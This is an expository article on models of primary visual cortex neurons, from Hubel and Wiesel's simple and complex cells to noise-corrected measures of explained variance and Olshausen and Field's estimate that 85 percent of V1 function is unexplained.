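# Unexplained Variance in Visual Cortex and in Sparse Dictionaries of Neural Networks

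## What did Hubel and Wiesel's models say a neuron in visual cortex does?

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Much of what neuroscientists believe about V1 goes back to experiments on cats that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began in the late 1950s. They found neurons that fired when a line or edge at a particular angle fell on one small part of the retina, but barely fired for most other patterns. Later researchers called these cells edge detectors or bar detectors and built mathematical models of them.

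A name such as "edge detector" can be correct and still describe only a small part of what a neuron does. To measure what the name leaves out, one can turn it into a model, use the model to predict the neuron's responses, and compare the predictions with the actual responses. In V1, such models left much of the response unexplained, especially for natural scenes. People who study artificial neural networks have since found a similar gap when they approximate a network's internal activity with a sum of a few nameable components, which never matches the activity exactly. Judging the gap in V1 requires knowing what the models were.

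### From the eye to the cortex

Rods and cones at the back of the eye turn light into electrical signals. Other retinal cells process these signals and pass them to the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. In cats and primates, the main route to the cortex runs through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, to V1. A neuron at any of these stages responds to light only within a limited region of the visual field, called its receptive field.

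In 1953, Stephen Kuffler used small spots of light to map the receptive fields of ganglion cells in the cat's retina and found that they were concentric. In an "on"-centre cell, light in a central disc raised the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowered it; "off"-centre cells did the opposite. LGN cells have similar receptive fields. A concentric field has no preferred orientation, so a bar of light drives such a cell about equally well at any angle.

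Hubel and Wiesel tested cells in the cortex with spots like Kuffler's and at first had no success. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts that in 1958, after hours on a single cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the ophthalmoscope and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow of the slide's edge as it crossed the retina, and the dot had little effect.

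In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from the striate cortex (V1) of 24 lightly anaesthetised cats, one cell at a time, with a fine tungsten electrode. They shone spots of light, often about 1° across (twice the width of the full moon), on the retina. They drew a cross wherever light raised the cell's firing rate and a triangle wherever it suppressed firing or the cell fired as the light went off. Of several hundred cells, they studied 45 thoroughly, for two to nine hours each.

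In these maps the excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side, often as a long narrow strip of one type flanked on both sides by the other. The strip was vertical in some cells and horizontal or oblique in others. In one cell with a vertical excitatory strip, a 1° spot on the strip gave a weak response, and an 8° spot over the whole field gave none because the flanks cancelled the effect of the strip. A vertical slit of light 1° wide and 8° long, placed along the strip, drove the cell strongly. The same slit placed horizontally had no effect because it covered a little of the strip and more of the flanks, so the map alone accounted for the cell's tuning.

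### Simple cells and complex cells

Three years later the sample had grown to 303 cells from 40 cats. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 233 of them as "simple". The definition had four parts:

1. The field divides into distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions.
2. Within a region the effects of light add up, so a large spot confined to it does more than a small one.
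3. Regions of opposite kind work against each other.
4. From a map of the regions one can predict the responses to spots of other shapes, still or moving.

The first three parts describe what an experimenter sees while mapping the cell. The fourth says that the experimenter can use this map, made with small spots, to predict the cell's response to a slit or an edge they have not yet shown it. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) calls this part crucial, which fits the paper's view that neuroscientists know what the visual system does when they can predict its response to arbitrary stimuli. By that standard, they would know the function of a simple cell that fully met the fourth part.

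Hubel and Wiesel claimed only that prediction was "usually" possible, and "in a qualitative way". They had studied 117 of the 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, so they were less sure of the layout of those fields, and they allowed that some of these cells might have turned out to be complex on further study. The definition is also partly circular. Carandini and colleagues observe that anyone who applies its fourth part literally must reclassify a cell as complex whenever the map fails to predict its responses. Simple cells are then understood by definition.

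The remaining 70 cells were complex cells. Small spots produced either no response or a mixture of "on" and "off" responses throughout the field, so Hubel and Wiesel had to find the effective stimulus by trial and error. One cell responded only weakly to anything they projected on the screen, but fired vigorously when they held a strip of black tape against it. The strip had to be horizontal to within about 10°, but it could lie anywhere in a field 5° across. Complex cells were typically as selective for orientation as simple cells, but much less selective for position.

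Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to explain both simple and complex cells. In their scheme, a row of LGN cells whose "on" centres lie along a straight line all excite one simple cell, giving it an elongated excitatory strip. Several simple cells with the same orientation, and with receptive fields staggered across the retina, then excite one complex cell. A line at that orientation anywhere in their combined area excites at least one of the simple cells. Hubel and Wiesel called the diagrams tentative and asked readers not to take them literally.

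Later researchers who used the same criteria found simple and complex cells in roughly equal numbers, though Carandini and colleagues also report evidence for a continuum between them. In his lecture slides *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Bruno Olshausen asked whether the classes are real or a product of stimulating neurons with bars of light.

### The models, written out

The definition of the simple cell is still in use. The 2025 paper *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* restates it with "roughly linear summation" as one of the defining properties. Linear summation is the mathematical form of the definition's fourth part, because if a cell only adds up weighted light, the map of weights determines its response to every image.

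Write an image as a list of numbers I, one for each pixel, positive where the pixel is brighter than the average grey and negative where it is darker. Write the receptive field as a list of weights K of the same length, positive where light excites the cell and negative where light inhibits it. The **linear receptive field** model multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds the products:

K·I = K₁I₁ + K₂I₂ + … + KₙIₙ

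The sum is large when the image resembles the filter K. For moving images, the list I also includes pixels from the recent past, and K has a weight for each position at each delay.

A weighted sum can fall below zero and a firing rate cannot. The **linear-nonlinear model** therefore passes the sum through a fixed function f:

r = f(K·I)

Here r is the firing rate. In the most common version, f replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged (half-wave rectification). In another version, f replaces negative values with zero and squares positive values (half-squaring). An experimenter can estimate K for a real neuron by presenting random noise images and averaging the ones that came just before each spike.

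That averaging fails for a complex cell. Such a cell may fire for a bright bar and for a dark bar in the same place, and the two cancel in the average. The **energy model**, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen published in 1985, uses two filters, K and K′, with the same orientation and stripe width. K′ is shifted by a quarter of a cycle, which is half the width of one stripe. The model squares both sums and adds them:

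r = (K·I)² + (K′·I)²

A row of four pixels is enough to show the difference. Let K = (−1, −1, +1, +1), a filter for an edge with its dark side on the left. The four pixels make up one full cycle, so shifting K by a quarter-cycle moves it one pixel and gives K′ = (−1, +1, +1, −1). The simple cell in the table uses half-wave rectification.

| Image | K·I | K′·I | Simple cell | Energy-model cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
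| Edge, dark on the left (−1, −1, +1, +1) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Reversed edge (+1, +1, −1, −1) | −4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Stripes moved one pixel (−1, +1, +1, −1) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

The simple cell fires for the edge but not for the same edge with light and dark swapped. The energy-model cell responds equally to both because it squares its filters' outputs, which removes the sign. The bottom row shows why it needs two filters. As the pattern moves out of line with K, it moves into line with K′, so the sum of the squared outputs stays the same.

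The energy model does not describe all the cells Hubel and Wiesel called complex. One of these cells responded to vertical edges across about 16° of the visual field, as a complex cell should, but it gave an "on" response when the light was to the left and an "off" response when the light was to the right. In the energy model, a mirror-image edge cannot reverse the response.

Two further observations fit none of these formulas. A V1 neuron's response levels off as contrast rises, and a second pattern that evokes nothing by itself can weaken the response to the cell's best stimulus. David Heeger accounted for both in 1992 with **divisive normalization**. Let E be the half-squared sum of the neuron in question, and E₁, E₂, …, Eₘ the half-squared sums of all the neurons whose fields cover the same part of the visual field. Then, apart from a scale factor,

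r = E / (σ² + E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₘ)

where σ is a constant. If the contrast of the image grows by a factor c, every E grows by c². At low contrast σ² dominates the denominator and the response rises with c². At high contrast σ² hardly matters, the factors of c² cancel, and the response settles at a ceiling. A superimposed pattern that the neuron itself ignores still excites its neighbours, so it enlarges the denominator only. Heeger pictured the division as inhibition from those neighbours. Proponents of the model later favoured a different physiological mechanism while keeping more or less the same arithmetic, an irony that Carandini and colleagues (Heeger's collaborator Matteo Carandini among them) point out themselves.

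Olshausen's slides put these pieces into one diagram under the label "standard model": a linear receptive field, normalization by neighbouring neurons, and a pointwise nonlinearity.

### From detectors to a doctrine

The idea that a sensory neuron detects something in particular also came from research on frogs. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while using magnets to move small objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the eye. They wanted to test the frog's responses to things that matter to it, as well as to spots of light. They found four main groups of fibres and named each for what it detects: sustained contrast, convexity, moving edges and dimming.

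The experimenters were most impressed by the convexity detectors, which they were tempted to call "bug perceivers". Such a fibre responded to a small dark object that entered its field and moved about in jerks, but not to the straight edge of a large object. It did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog. It fired briskly when they moved a fly-sized object across the still photograph, but stopped when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

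Lettvin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how the response varies with each property of a moving pattern, because that would require experiments on too many independent variables. To study curvature alone, they would have had to try all arrangements of three moving spots. They preferred to find the quality that excites a fibre most and name the fibre after it. This was a reasonable choice in 1959, and the photograph is a good test of the name. But a name chosen this way summarises the stimuli that the experimenters tried. Unlike K·I, it cannot be used to calculate the response to a new stimulus.

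In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), Horace Barlow recalled that he had at first believed little of the frog paper. He had recorded from the same kind of cell a few years earlier and had sometimes seen a preference for one direction of movement, but had not pursued it. By 1969 he was describing the frog's ganglion cells as performing "feature extraction", a step engineers had come to consider necessary for machine pattern recognition. He interpreted Hubel and Wiesel's wiring in a similar way. A simple cell is roughly a logical "and", since it needs all parts of the bar, and a complex cell is an "or", since it responds to a bar in any of several positions.

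Logical statements are either true or false, however, while neurons fire at graded rates. Barlow suggested that the rate represents how certain it is that the cell's "trigger feature" is present. For an idealised cell that detects brightening, he calculated the probability of the light it had just received if nothing had changed, and took the negative logarithm of that probability as the signal. Ganglion cells in cats behaved somewhat like this, except that their responses levelled off at about 100 impulses a second.

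The linear-nonlinear model is a problem for this reading because a faint edge in the right position and a strong edge in the wrong position can produce the same firing rate. The four-pixel filter gives a sum of 2 for its edge at half contrast, (−½, −½, +½, +½), and also for a full-contrast edge one pixel out of place, (−1, +1, +1, +1). The rate of this one cell therefore cannot show how certain it is that an edge lies at that spot, and a reader of the signal would have to compare many cells.

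Barlow nonetheless gave the detector view its fullest statement in 1972, in *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?*. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces the article's five "dogmas". They hold that perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of very many, that each of these neurons stands for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word denotes, and that a high firing rate means high certainty that the pattern is there. The most important dogma for method holds that a description of what single cells send to one another, and of how they respond, is complete enough for understanding the nervous system, which made the search for each neuron's feature a program for the whole brain.

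The vision theorist David Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors the cells' activity, but he objected that the dogma leaves out the theory of the computation, which explains what problem the cells solve. More recent critics doubt that each neuron represents a particular feature. Eichenbaum (2018), in *Barlow versus Hebb*, points to neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and other higher areas that respond to mixtures of features and change their tuning with the task. These neurons are weaker evidence about V1, where the case for feature detectors was always strongest.

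### What the models predict well

The fairest test of the simple-cell definition is to map a cell with one kind of stimulus and predict its response to another. From the late 1970s onwards, several laboratories did this with gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes. An experimenter can vary their orientation, their spatial frequency (how many stripes fit into a degree of the visual field) and their temporal frequency (how fast the stripes drift past). The laboratories used a simple cell's map in space and time to compute the weighted sum for each grating, then looked for the grating with the largest sum. Carandini and colleagues judge the result convincing, reporting that the map precisely predicts the orientation, spatial frequency and temporal frequency that drive the real cell best.

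The simple-cell model partly explains why some cells respond more strongly to one direction of movement than to the opposite one. In one cell reported in 1959, an inhibitory strip lay between a strong excitatory flank on the left and a weaker one on the right. The cell responded vigorously to a slit moving down and to the left, from the strip towards the strong flank, and feebly to the opposite movement. By 1962 Hubel and Wiesel could usually trace such differences in simple cells to unequal flanks. But the linear sum alone incorrectly predicts the relative size of the responses to the two directions. It also makes tuning too broad, predicting responses to tilts and stripe widths that the real cell does not respond to.

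The nonlinear stages correct much of this error. A neuron fires only when its membrane voltage passes a threshold, which removes weak responses and spares strong ones. This narrows the tuning and exaggerates the preference for one direction. Recordings from inside simple cells support this explanation, since the voltage before the threshold follows the linear prediction more closely than the spikes do. Normalization then corrects some smaller errors in the predicted responses to moving and stationary gratings. These models give their cleanest predictions for bars and gratings, and they accounted for much less of the neurons' responses to natural scenes.

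## How is an unexplained response told apart from noise?

A V1 neuron shown the same photograph twice may fire four spikes the first time and seven the second. A model whose only input is the image gives the same prediction both times, so it is wrong at least once and cannot score 100 percent. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* that a correlation of 0.5 between prediction and response could come from an excellent model of a noisy recording or a rather poor model of a clean one. Measuring how much of V1's response to natural scenes the standard model misses therefore requires separating the model's errors from the neuron's noise.

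### One model, three scores

Suppose an experimenter shows a neuron many images, n times each. The neuron's expected response to an image is the value its average response would approach with endless repeats. The variance of the expected responses across images (their average squared distance from their mean) is the signal variance, S. Single responses to the same image vary around its expected response, and the variance of these deviations is the noise variance, N. The total variance of single-trial responses is S + N. Averaging n repeats doesn't change the signal variance but divides the noise variance by n, so the total variance of the averaged responses is S + N/n.

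Only S is **explainable variance**, since no model of the image can predict the scatter. The explained variance is the total variance minus the model's mean squared error. A model that knew every expected response exactly would still have an error of N/n, which sets the best possible score, or **noise ceiling**:

ceiling = S / (S + N/n)

One can also take the noise out of the score altogether by subtracting it from both the error and the total:

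fraction of explainable variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

Here the noise variance is N for single trials and N/n for averages. In *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, Pospisil and Bair (2021) credit this measure to Cadena and colleagues.

For example, a neuron might have a signal variance of 1 and a single-trial noise variance of 3, with each image shown ten times. The model captures 0.4 of the signal variance and misses the other 0.6.

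| What the model has to explain | Total variance | Model's error | This model's score | Perfect model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trials | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.6 + 3 = 3.6 | 10% | 25% |
| Average of ten trials | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 31% | 77% |
| Explainable variance only | 1 | 0.6 | 40% | 100% |

All three scores are correct, and models reported at "10 percent" in one paper and "40 percent" in another may be equally good.

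Many laboratories report correlations instead of the fraction of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation (for predictions of the right size). As correlations, the three scores are 0.32, 0.55 and 0.63. The last is the **normalized correlation**, the correlation with the averaged response divided by the highest correlation that any model could reach, here 0.55/0.88. It is easy to misread 0.63 as 63 percent of the explainable variance, but it corresponds to about 40 percent.

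### Estimating the noise from repeats

Experimenters can show each image only a few times, so they estimate S and N from those repeats. To estimate N, they compute the variance of each image's n responses around their mean (dividing by n − 1 because the mean comes from the same responses), then average over images. To estimate S, they subtract N/n from the variance of the mean responses across images.

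Sahani and Linden (2003), in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, derived an equivalent estimate for continuous recordings. Let P₁ be the variance of a single trial over time, averaged over trials, and Pₐ the variance of the trial average. Then

S = (n·Pₐ − P₁) / (n − 1)

In the example, this is (10 × 1.3 − 4)/9 = 1. The estimate requires the noise to be independent between trials, but the noise can vary in strength across stimuli and be correlated between neighbouring moments of a trial. Dividing the explained variance by S removes the downward bias that comes from counting noise as variance the model should have explained.

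An older shortcut was to compare the model's correlation with a response to the correlation between two responses to the same stimulus. Sahani and Linden warned that this overstates the model's performance. Both responses contain noise, while the model's prediction contains none. In the example, two single trials correlate at S/(S + N) = 0.25 and the model correlates with a single trial at 0.32, so a model that misses most of the signal seems to exceed the neuron's own reliability.

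Hsu, Borst and Theunissen repaired the shortcut in 2004. They split the trials into two halves, averaged each half and measured the correlation c between the averages. From c they calculated the highest correlation that a noiseless prediction could reach with the average of all the trials:

CCmax = √(2 / (1 + 1/c))

With five trials in each half, c is 1/1.6 = 0.625 and CCmax is 0.88, the square root of the 77 percent in the table. The method corrects the same downward bias as Sahani and Linden's, but the answer varies with the split, and 20 trials allow 92,378 different splits. Schoppe and colleagues showed that the splitting is unnecessary. If y is the averaged response and ŷ the prediction, then

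CCnorm = Cov(y, ŷ) / √(Var(ŷ) · S)

with S from Sahani and Linden's formula. This gets rid of the imprecision of random splits; the bias it corrects is the same one. Normalized correlation is still a usual measure, for instance in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* (2026).

The two kinds of score diverge when a model gets the size of the responses wrong. Suppose the model in the example predicts the same ups and downs at twice the correct size. Its fraction of explainable variance explained drops from 40 percent to zero, and at three times the correct size it falls to −120 percent. The normalized correlation is 0.63 in all three cases. In recordings from the auditory cortex of ferrets, Schoppe and colleagues found neurons with clearly negative scores on Sahani and Linden's measure even though their squared normalized correlations were 20 to 30 percent.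 A few such neurons pulled the average across 77 neurons down to 15 percent, and counting negative scores as zero would have raised it to over 19 percent. Pospisil and Bair consider this easy to fix, because the two measures agree if the predictions are first rescaled to fit the data.

Pospisil and Bair also corrected a smaller bias that runs the other way. A squared correlation cannot be negative, so even a model that has nothing to do with the neuron picks up a little credit by chance. Their estimator therefore subtracts noise from the top of the fraction as well as the bottom. Let Yᵢ be the average response to image i out of m images, Ȳ the mean of these averages, and σ² the estimated single-trial noise variance. Shift and scale the predictions νᵢ so that they average zero and their squares sum to 1. Then

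r² = [(Σ νᵢYᵢ)² − σ²/n] / [Σ (Yᵢ − Ȳ)² − (m − 1)σ²/n]

With 100 images, the neuron in the example would on average give 40.3/129.7 before the subtractions and 40/100 after them. The correction to the numerator is trivial here, but with eight images it lowers the numerator from 3.5 to 3.2, nearly a tenth.

This formula assumes equal noise for every image, but raw spike counts vary more when they are high. Pospisil and Bair therefore take square roots of the counts first. If the spikes follow Poisson statistics, where the variance of the count equals its mean, the noise variance of the square root is about ¼ except at very low rates. An experimenter who showed each image only once can then use ¼ as the noise variance and still correct the score, though the correction relies on the Poisson assumption. *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses in the auditory system*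 (2025) uses a cruder convention, setting the normalized correlation equal to the raw one when there is a single trial. In the example, that would mean reporting 0.32 when the right value is 0.63.

Pospisil and Bair tested published noise corrections on simulated neurons with 362 stimuli and four repeats. Six gave similar results, including Hsu's, Schoppe's, the rescaled version of Sahani and Linden's, and the formula used in the table, with Pospisil and Bair's own slightly ahead. Others were far off. When the true value was 50 percent, the uncorrected score averaged 25 percent, and a normalization that Yamins and colleagues had used averaged 104 percent. Dividing by the square of the noise ceiling, which counts the noise twice, also gives about 104 percent.

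Even a good correction removes only bias, and the estimate can still be very uncertain. If S is small, the estimate divides one uncertain number by another, and Schoppe and colleagues warn that the normalized correlation may then be far too large or require the square root of a negative number. For one neuron in the motion area MT, Pospisil and Bair obtained an estimate of 0.59, which looks respectable, but its confidence interval ran from 0 to 1, so the recording could not be used to judge how well the model fit.

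### Noise in the fitted model

Noise affects the fitting of a model as well as its testing, because the experimenter fits the model's weights to a limited number of noisy responses. Sahani and Linden therefore bracketed a model's true performance between its score on the data used to fit it, which is too high, and its score on fresh data, which is too low. They extrapolated both scores across their recordings to zero noise, and found that models linear in the sound's spectrogram captured at most 40 percent of the stimulus-related variance in the auditory cortex of mice and rats.

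David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, also extrapolated, and one of their V1 neurons provides a real case similar to the worked example. They recorded from awake macaques during films that imitated natural viewing, and fitted a model related to the energy model. For this neuron, the model explained 10 percent of the variance of a single trial. The inverse of such a score, plotted against the inverse of the number of trials, should fall on a straight line (in the worked example, 1/score = 2.5 + 7.5/n). David and Gallant extended the line to infinitely many test trials and got 18 percent. They then did the same for the amount of fitting data, extrapolating beyond their 11,000 samples, and got 25 percent.

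The estimators of Hsu, Schoppe and Pospisil target the 18 percent figure. David and Gallant's "explainable variance" corresponds to the 25 percent figure, so two papers can use the phrase for different things. The larger figure is useful because it estimates what this type of model could do with unlimited data, but it is less reliable. The predictions were still improving when the data ran out, and Pospisil and Bair note that the method came with no evaluation of its bias or variance.

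### Bins, repeats and missing neurons

Carandini and colleagues complained in 2005 that the field had not agreed on what timescale of responses to predict or how to measure model quality. The sections of their own review use different measures. Köster and Olshausen warn in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function* (2013) that published values of r² depend strongly on the width of the time bins and the number of trials.

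A bin is the stretch of time over which the experimenter counts spikes. David and Gallant used bins of 14 milliseconds and Köster and Olshausen used 20, while the MT recordings that Pospisil and Bair reanalysed used two seconds. If the expected response is the same in two neighbouring bins and their noise is independent, merging them halves the noise variance of the firing rate. In the example, N falls from 3 to 1.5, the single-trial score rises from 10 to 16 percent and the ceiling rises from 25 to 40 percent, so the corrected score stays at 40 percent. But the expected response often changes between bins, and merging then averages away some of the signal along with the noise. If the model was especially poor at predicting those fast changes, its corrected score rises too. Dividing by the ceiling doesn't correct for this, because the wider bins have changed the signal to be explained.

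Averaging over more repeats raises the score. With 60 repeats, the number Köster and Olshausen used, the model in the example would explain 38 percent of the variance of the average response, compared with 31 percent with ten. Köster and Olshausen object that scores on averages give "the illusion of good model performance" even where predicting a single trial is nearly impossible. They therefore also scored their models on single trials, against a benchmark that predicts each trial from the average of all the others. Their objection is a good one if the aim is to predict what the neuron will do next. The average is the right target for learning how the neuron's response depends on the image, provided that the number of repeats is reported with the score.

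Some neurons drop out of these analyses. Sahani and Linden kept only the 92 of 205 recordings whose signal variance was more than one standard error above zero. David and Gallant's fully corrected averages cover 49 of 72 neurons because the extrapolation failed on small data sets. Pospisil and Bair tested whether the experiment had enough trials to detect reliably that the neuron responds differently to different stimuli. Up to about 40 percent of the neurons in some modern data sets failed this lenient test.

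Leaving out noisy neurons raises an uncorrected average even if the model is equally good for them. If the example included a second neuron with a noise variance of 12 and an equally good model, that neuron's single-trial score would be 3 percent, and dropping it would raise the average from 6.5 percent to 10. The corrected average would be 40 percent either way, but only because the model is assumed to be equally good for both neurons. In the MT data, a simple tuning curve explained less than three quarters of the variance in 8 of the 81 neurons with the clearest signals and in 39 of the other 81. Pospisil and Bair caution that some of that difference is scatter in the noisier estimates, and it is hard to say how much. A corrected average therefore describes neurons that respond reliably to the stimuli in the experiment, and it may not hold for the rest.

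### What counts as noise

In all these formulas, noise means whatever fails to repeat when the stimulus repeats. Sahani and Linden stated that this variability might be random or might reflect meaningful changes in the animal's internal state, and that a model of the stimulus has to treat it as noise in both cases. Conversely, if an animal moves its eyes in the same way each time a certain image appears, the effect on the neuron repeats and counts as signal, even though it isn't part of the neuron's response to the image.

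A neuron's ceiling can also change over time. Köster and Olshausen recorded from anaesthetised cats and saw responsiveness to the same 30-second film clip rise and fall over minutes. Some of their models outscored the benchmark computed from repeats, which could happen if the cortex was more responsive during the long film used for fitting than during the repeated clip. Even a model with a perfect score on explainable variance would not explain why a neuron's response changes while the image stays the same. For the neuron in the example, those changes make up three quarters of the variance on any single trial.

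## Where does the figure of 85 percent come from?

By 2005, models of V1 explained roughly 30 to 40 percent of the explainable variance in the neurons' responses to natural scenes. That year, Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* that about 85 percent of V1's function was still unexplained. Their figure is higher than the 60 to 70 percent of variance that the models left unexplained because they also counted the neurons that experimenters had never properly studied.

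They first posed the matter as a question in a chapter titled "What is the other 85 percent of V1 doing?", which van Hemmen and Sejnowski (2006) included in *23 Problems in Systems Neuroscience*. The editors had asked each contributor to formulate one problem, following the example of David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 problems in mathematics. Olshausen lists the chapter in *Publications* as the previous version of the article, although the book has the later date.

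### Two fractions and their product

Olshausen, in *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, a later set of lecture slides, presents the estimate in one diagram. One axis is the proportion of cells studied, about 0.4. The other is the variance explained in those cells, 0.3 to 0.4. Multiplying them gives the part of V1 that the models account for:

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

That leaves 84 to 88 percent, or about 85.

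The 0.4 for cells studied is itself based on three estimates. In the slides from 2004, Olshausen supposes that experimenters miss 5 to 10 percent of V1 neurons because their spikes are too small for the electrode, another 5 to 10 percent because they do not respond to the stimuli, and 50 to 60 percent because they fire too rarely. If no neuron belonged to two of these groups, the losses would total 60 to 80 percent and leave 20 to 40 percent sampled. Olshausen allows for some overlap and calls 40 percent a generous estimate. If the three causes were independent, the sampled fraction would lie between 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.32 and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.45, and 40 percent is near the middle of that range.

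Low firing rates account for most of the loss. The slides assume that rates across V1 follow an exponential distribution, with many quiet neurons and a few busy ones. If the mean rate is μ and experimenters overlook every neuron that fires more slowly than some threshold θ, the fraction they find is

e^(−θ/μ)

With a mean of 1 spike per second, a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 spikes per second would hide 50 to 60 percent of the neurons. With a mean of 4, the threshold would have to be about 2.8 to 3.7 to hide as many. Olshausen expected a low mean because of the energy the brain uses to produce spikes, so this part of the estimate is based on an energy budget and an assumed distribution rather than a count of silent cells.

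The table gives the percentage of V1 function left unaccounted for when either fraction changes.

| Neurons sampled | 20% of variance explained | 30% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96 | 94 | 92 | 84 |
| 40% | 92 | 88 | 84 | 68 |
| 70% | 86 | 79 | 72 | 44 |
| 100% | 80 | 70 | 60 | 20 |

If experimenters had sampled every neuron and the models still explained 40 percent of the variance, 60 percent would be unexplained. The same would be true if the models were perfect but experimenters had sampled only 40 percent of the neurons. Both fractions have to rise for the unexplained part to fall well below half. If the models became twice as accurate but the sampled fraction turned out to be half of what Olshausen and Field thought, the unexplained part would still be about 85 percent.

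### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the two fractions gives the unsampled neurons a score of zero. To see how much this matters, let s be the fraction of neurons sampled, v the variance explained in them, and w the variance that the same models would explain in the rest. Then

fraction accounted for = s·v + (1 − s)·w

Olshausen and Field set w to zero. With s = 0.4 and v = 0.35, the models then explain 14 percent of the variance. If they did half as well in the unsampled neurons as in the sampled ones, they would explain about 25 percent, and if they did equally well, 35 percent. Zero is a fair summary of what neuroscientists knew in 2005, since nobody had tested the models on unrecorded cells. But people who quote "85 percent" as the standard model's failure rate are treating zero as an estimate of how well the model does in those cells, and it is the most pessimistic estimate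 available.

The estimate also counts every neuron equally, whether it fires ten times a second or once a minute. Weighting by spikes gives a different answer. In an exponential distribution, the neurons above the threshold produce a share of all spikes equal to

(1 + θ/μ) · e^(−θ/μ)

When 40 percent of the neurons are above the threshold, they produce 77 percent of the spikes. Multiplying this by 0.3 to 0.4 gives 23 to 31 percent accounted for, and about 70 to 77 percent missing. It isn't obvious whether it is better to count neurons or spikes. A neuron that fires rarely may be important when it does fire, but both counts are reasonable measures of "V1 function", and Olshausen and Field's argument doesn't depend on counting neurons.

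A further assumption is that variance explained measures understanding. A model might predict a neuron well without showing what the neuron contributes to sight. The 85 percent is best read as an order of magnitude. Olshausen used it that way in his 2004 lecture, where his main points were that much about V1 remained unknown and that admitting this "opens the door to new theories".

### The five problems

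Olshausen and Field named five problems with the accepted picture of V1. Carandini and colleagues, whose 2005 review came out of a symposium at which Olshausen spoke, include a summary of them:

1. Biased sampling. An experimenter who hunts for cells with a single microelectrode tends to end up next to the most active ones.
2. Biased stimuli. Spots, gratings and white noise are ideal for characterising a linear system. In a nonlinear one, the responses to a limited set of stimuli need not reveal the response to a combination of them.
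3. Biased theories. Investigators and journal editors prefer a tidy story, so papers tend to show where a theory works and seldom where it fails. Olshausen and Field counted the division into simple and complex cells, and the belief that these cells detect edges, among the possible casualties.
4. Interdependence and context. Much of a V1 neuron's input comes from other cortical neurons, and what surrounds the receptive field changes the response.
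5. Ecological deviance. Models that work in the laboratory predict responses to natural scenes poorly.

The 0.4 for cells studied comes from biased sampling, and the 0.3 to 0.4 for variance explained comes from ecological deviance. The problems with stimuli, theories and context are not part of the multiplication, but they are reasons to doubt that more of the usual experiments would increase the product.

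In support of the objection to simple stimuli, Olshausen calculated that a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 grey levels can take 2³⁸⁴ different forms, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰. He concluded that searching the whole space of stimuli is impossible. But natural images are also far too numerous to test exhaustively, even if they make up only a tiny fraction of that space. Anyone who fits a model therefore has to assume something about the form of the nonlinearity. Olshausen and Field assumed that the nonlinearities that matter for vision are most likely to show up when the animal sees the kind of scene its visual system evolved to handle.

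### How well did models predict responses to natural scenes?

The main evidence for the range of 0.3 to 0.4 came from Jack Gallant's laboratory. In 2004 Stephen David, William Vinje and Gallant recorded from single V1 neurons while showing films that imitated the input a neuron would receive as an animal looked freely around a still, black-and-white scene. Their model broke each image into striped patterns of different orientation, stripe width and phase (the position of the stripes) and gave each pattern a weight. Because it kept the phases separate, it could describe both simple and complex cells. A linear filter accounted for timing, and an output nonlinearity turned the weighted sum into a firing rate.

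In the review by Carandini and colleagues, Gallant reports that this model predicted about 20 percent of the total variance. In a follow-up study, David and Gallant measured the noise and found that a related model, which discards phase, predicted about 40 percent of the explainable variance. Gallant called this the best current estimate for conventional models of V1. In V4, an area further along the visual pathway, the same kind of model predicted about 10 percent of the explainable variance in unpublished work that did not attempt to model the timing of the responses.

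Olshausen's contribution to the same review gives a different figure for the 2004 study, 30 to 40 percent of "the response variance". This conflicts with Gallant's average of 20 percent if both figures measure the same quantity. Gallant took part in the study and specifies total variance, so 20 percent is the more credible uncorrected score. Olshausen's range is close to the noise-corrected results, including the figure of about 35 percent of explainable variance in the review's joint conclusion. He therefore most likely used "the response variance" loosely to mean explainable variance. The review does not reconcile the two figures.

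Using the uncorrected score of 20 percent instead of the corrected 40 percent raises the unexplained part of V1 only from 84 to 92 percent. But the 92 percent would include trial-to-trial noise in the sampled neurons, so the calculation should use the corrected score.

David, Vinje and Gallant also tested whether a receptive field measured with one kind of stimulus could predict responses to another. They used natural films, rapid sequences of random gratings, and natural images shown in rapid random order. The random-order images combined natural patterns with unnatural timing, so the researchers could separate the effects of the two. They fitted the model separately to each kind of stimulus, and each fit predicted responses to its own kind better than responses to the others. Natural timing changed the measured receptive fields considerably. Natural patterns left excitatory tuning roughly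 stable but changed inhibitory tuning in complicated ways. The researchers thought the model's modest score was most likely due to its linear treatment of time.

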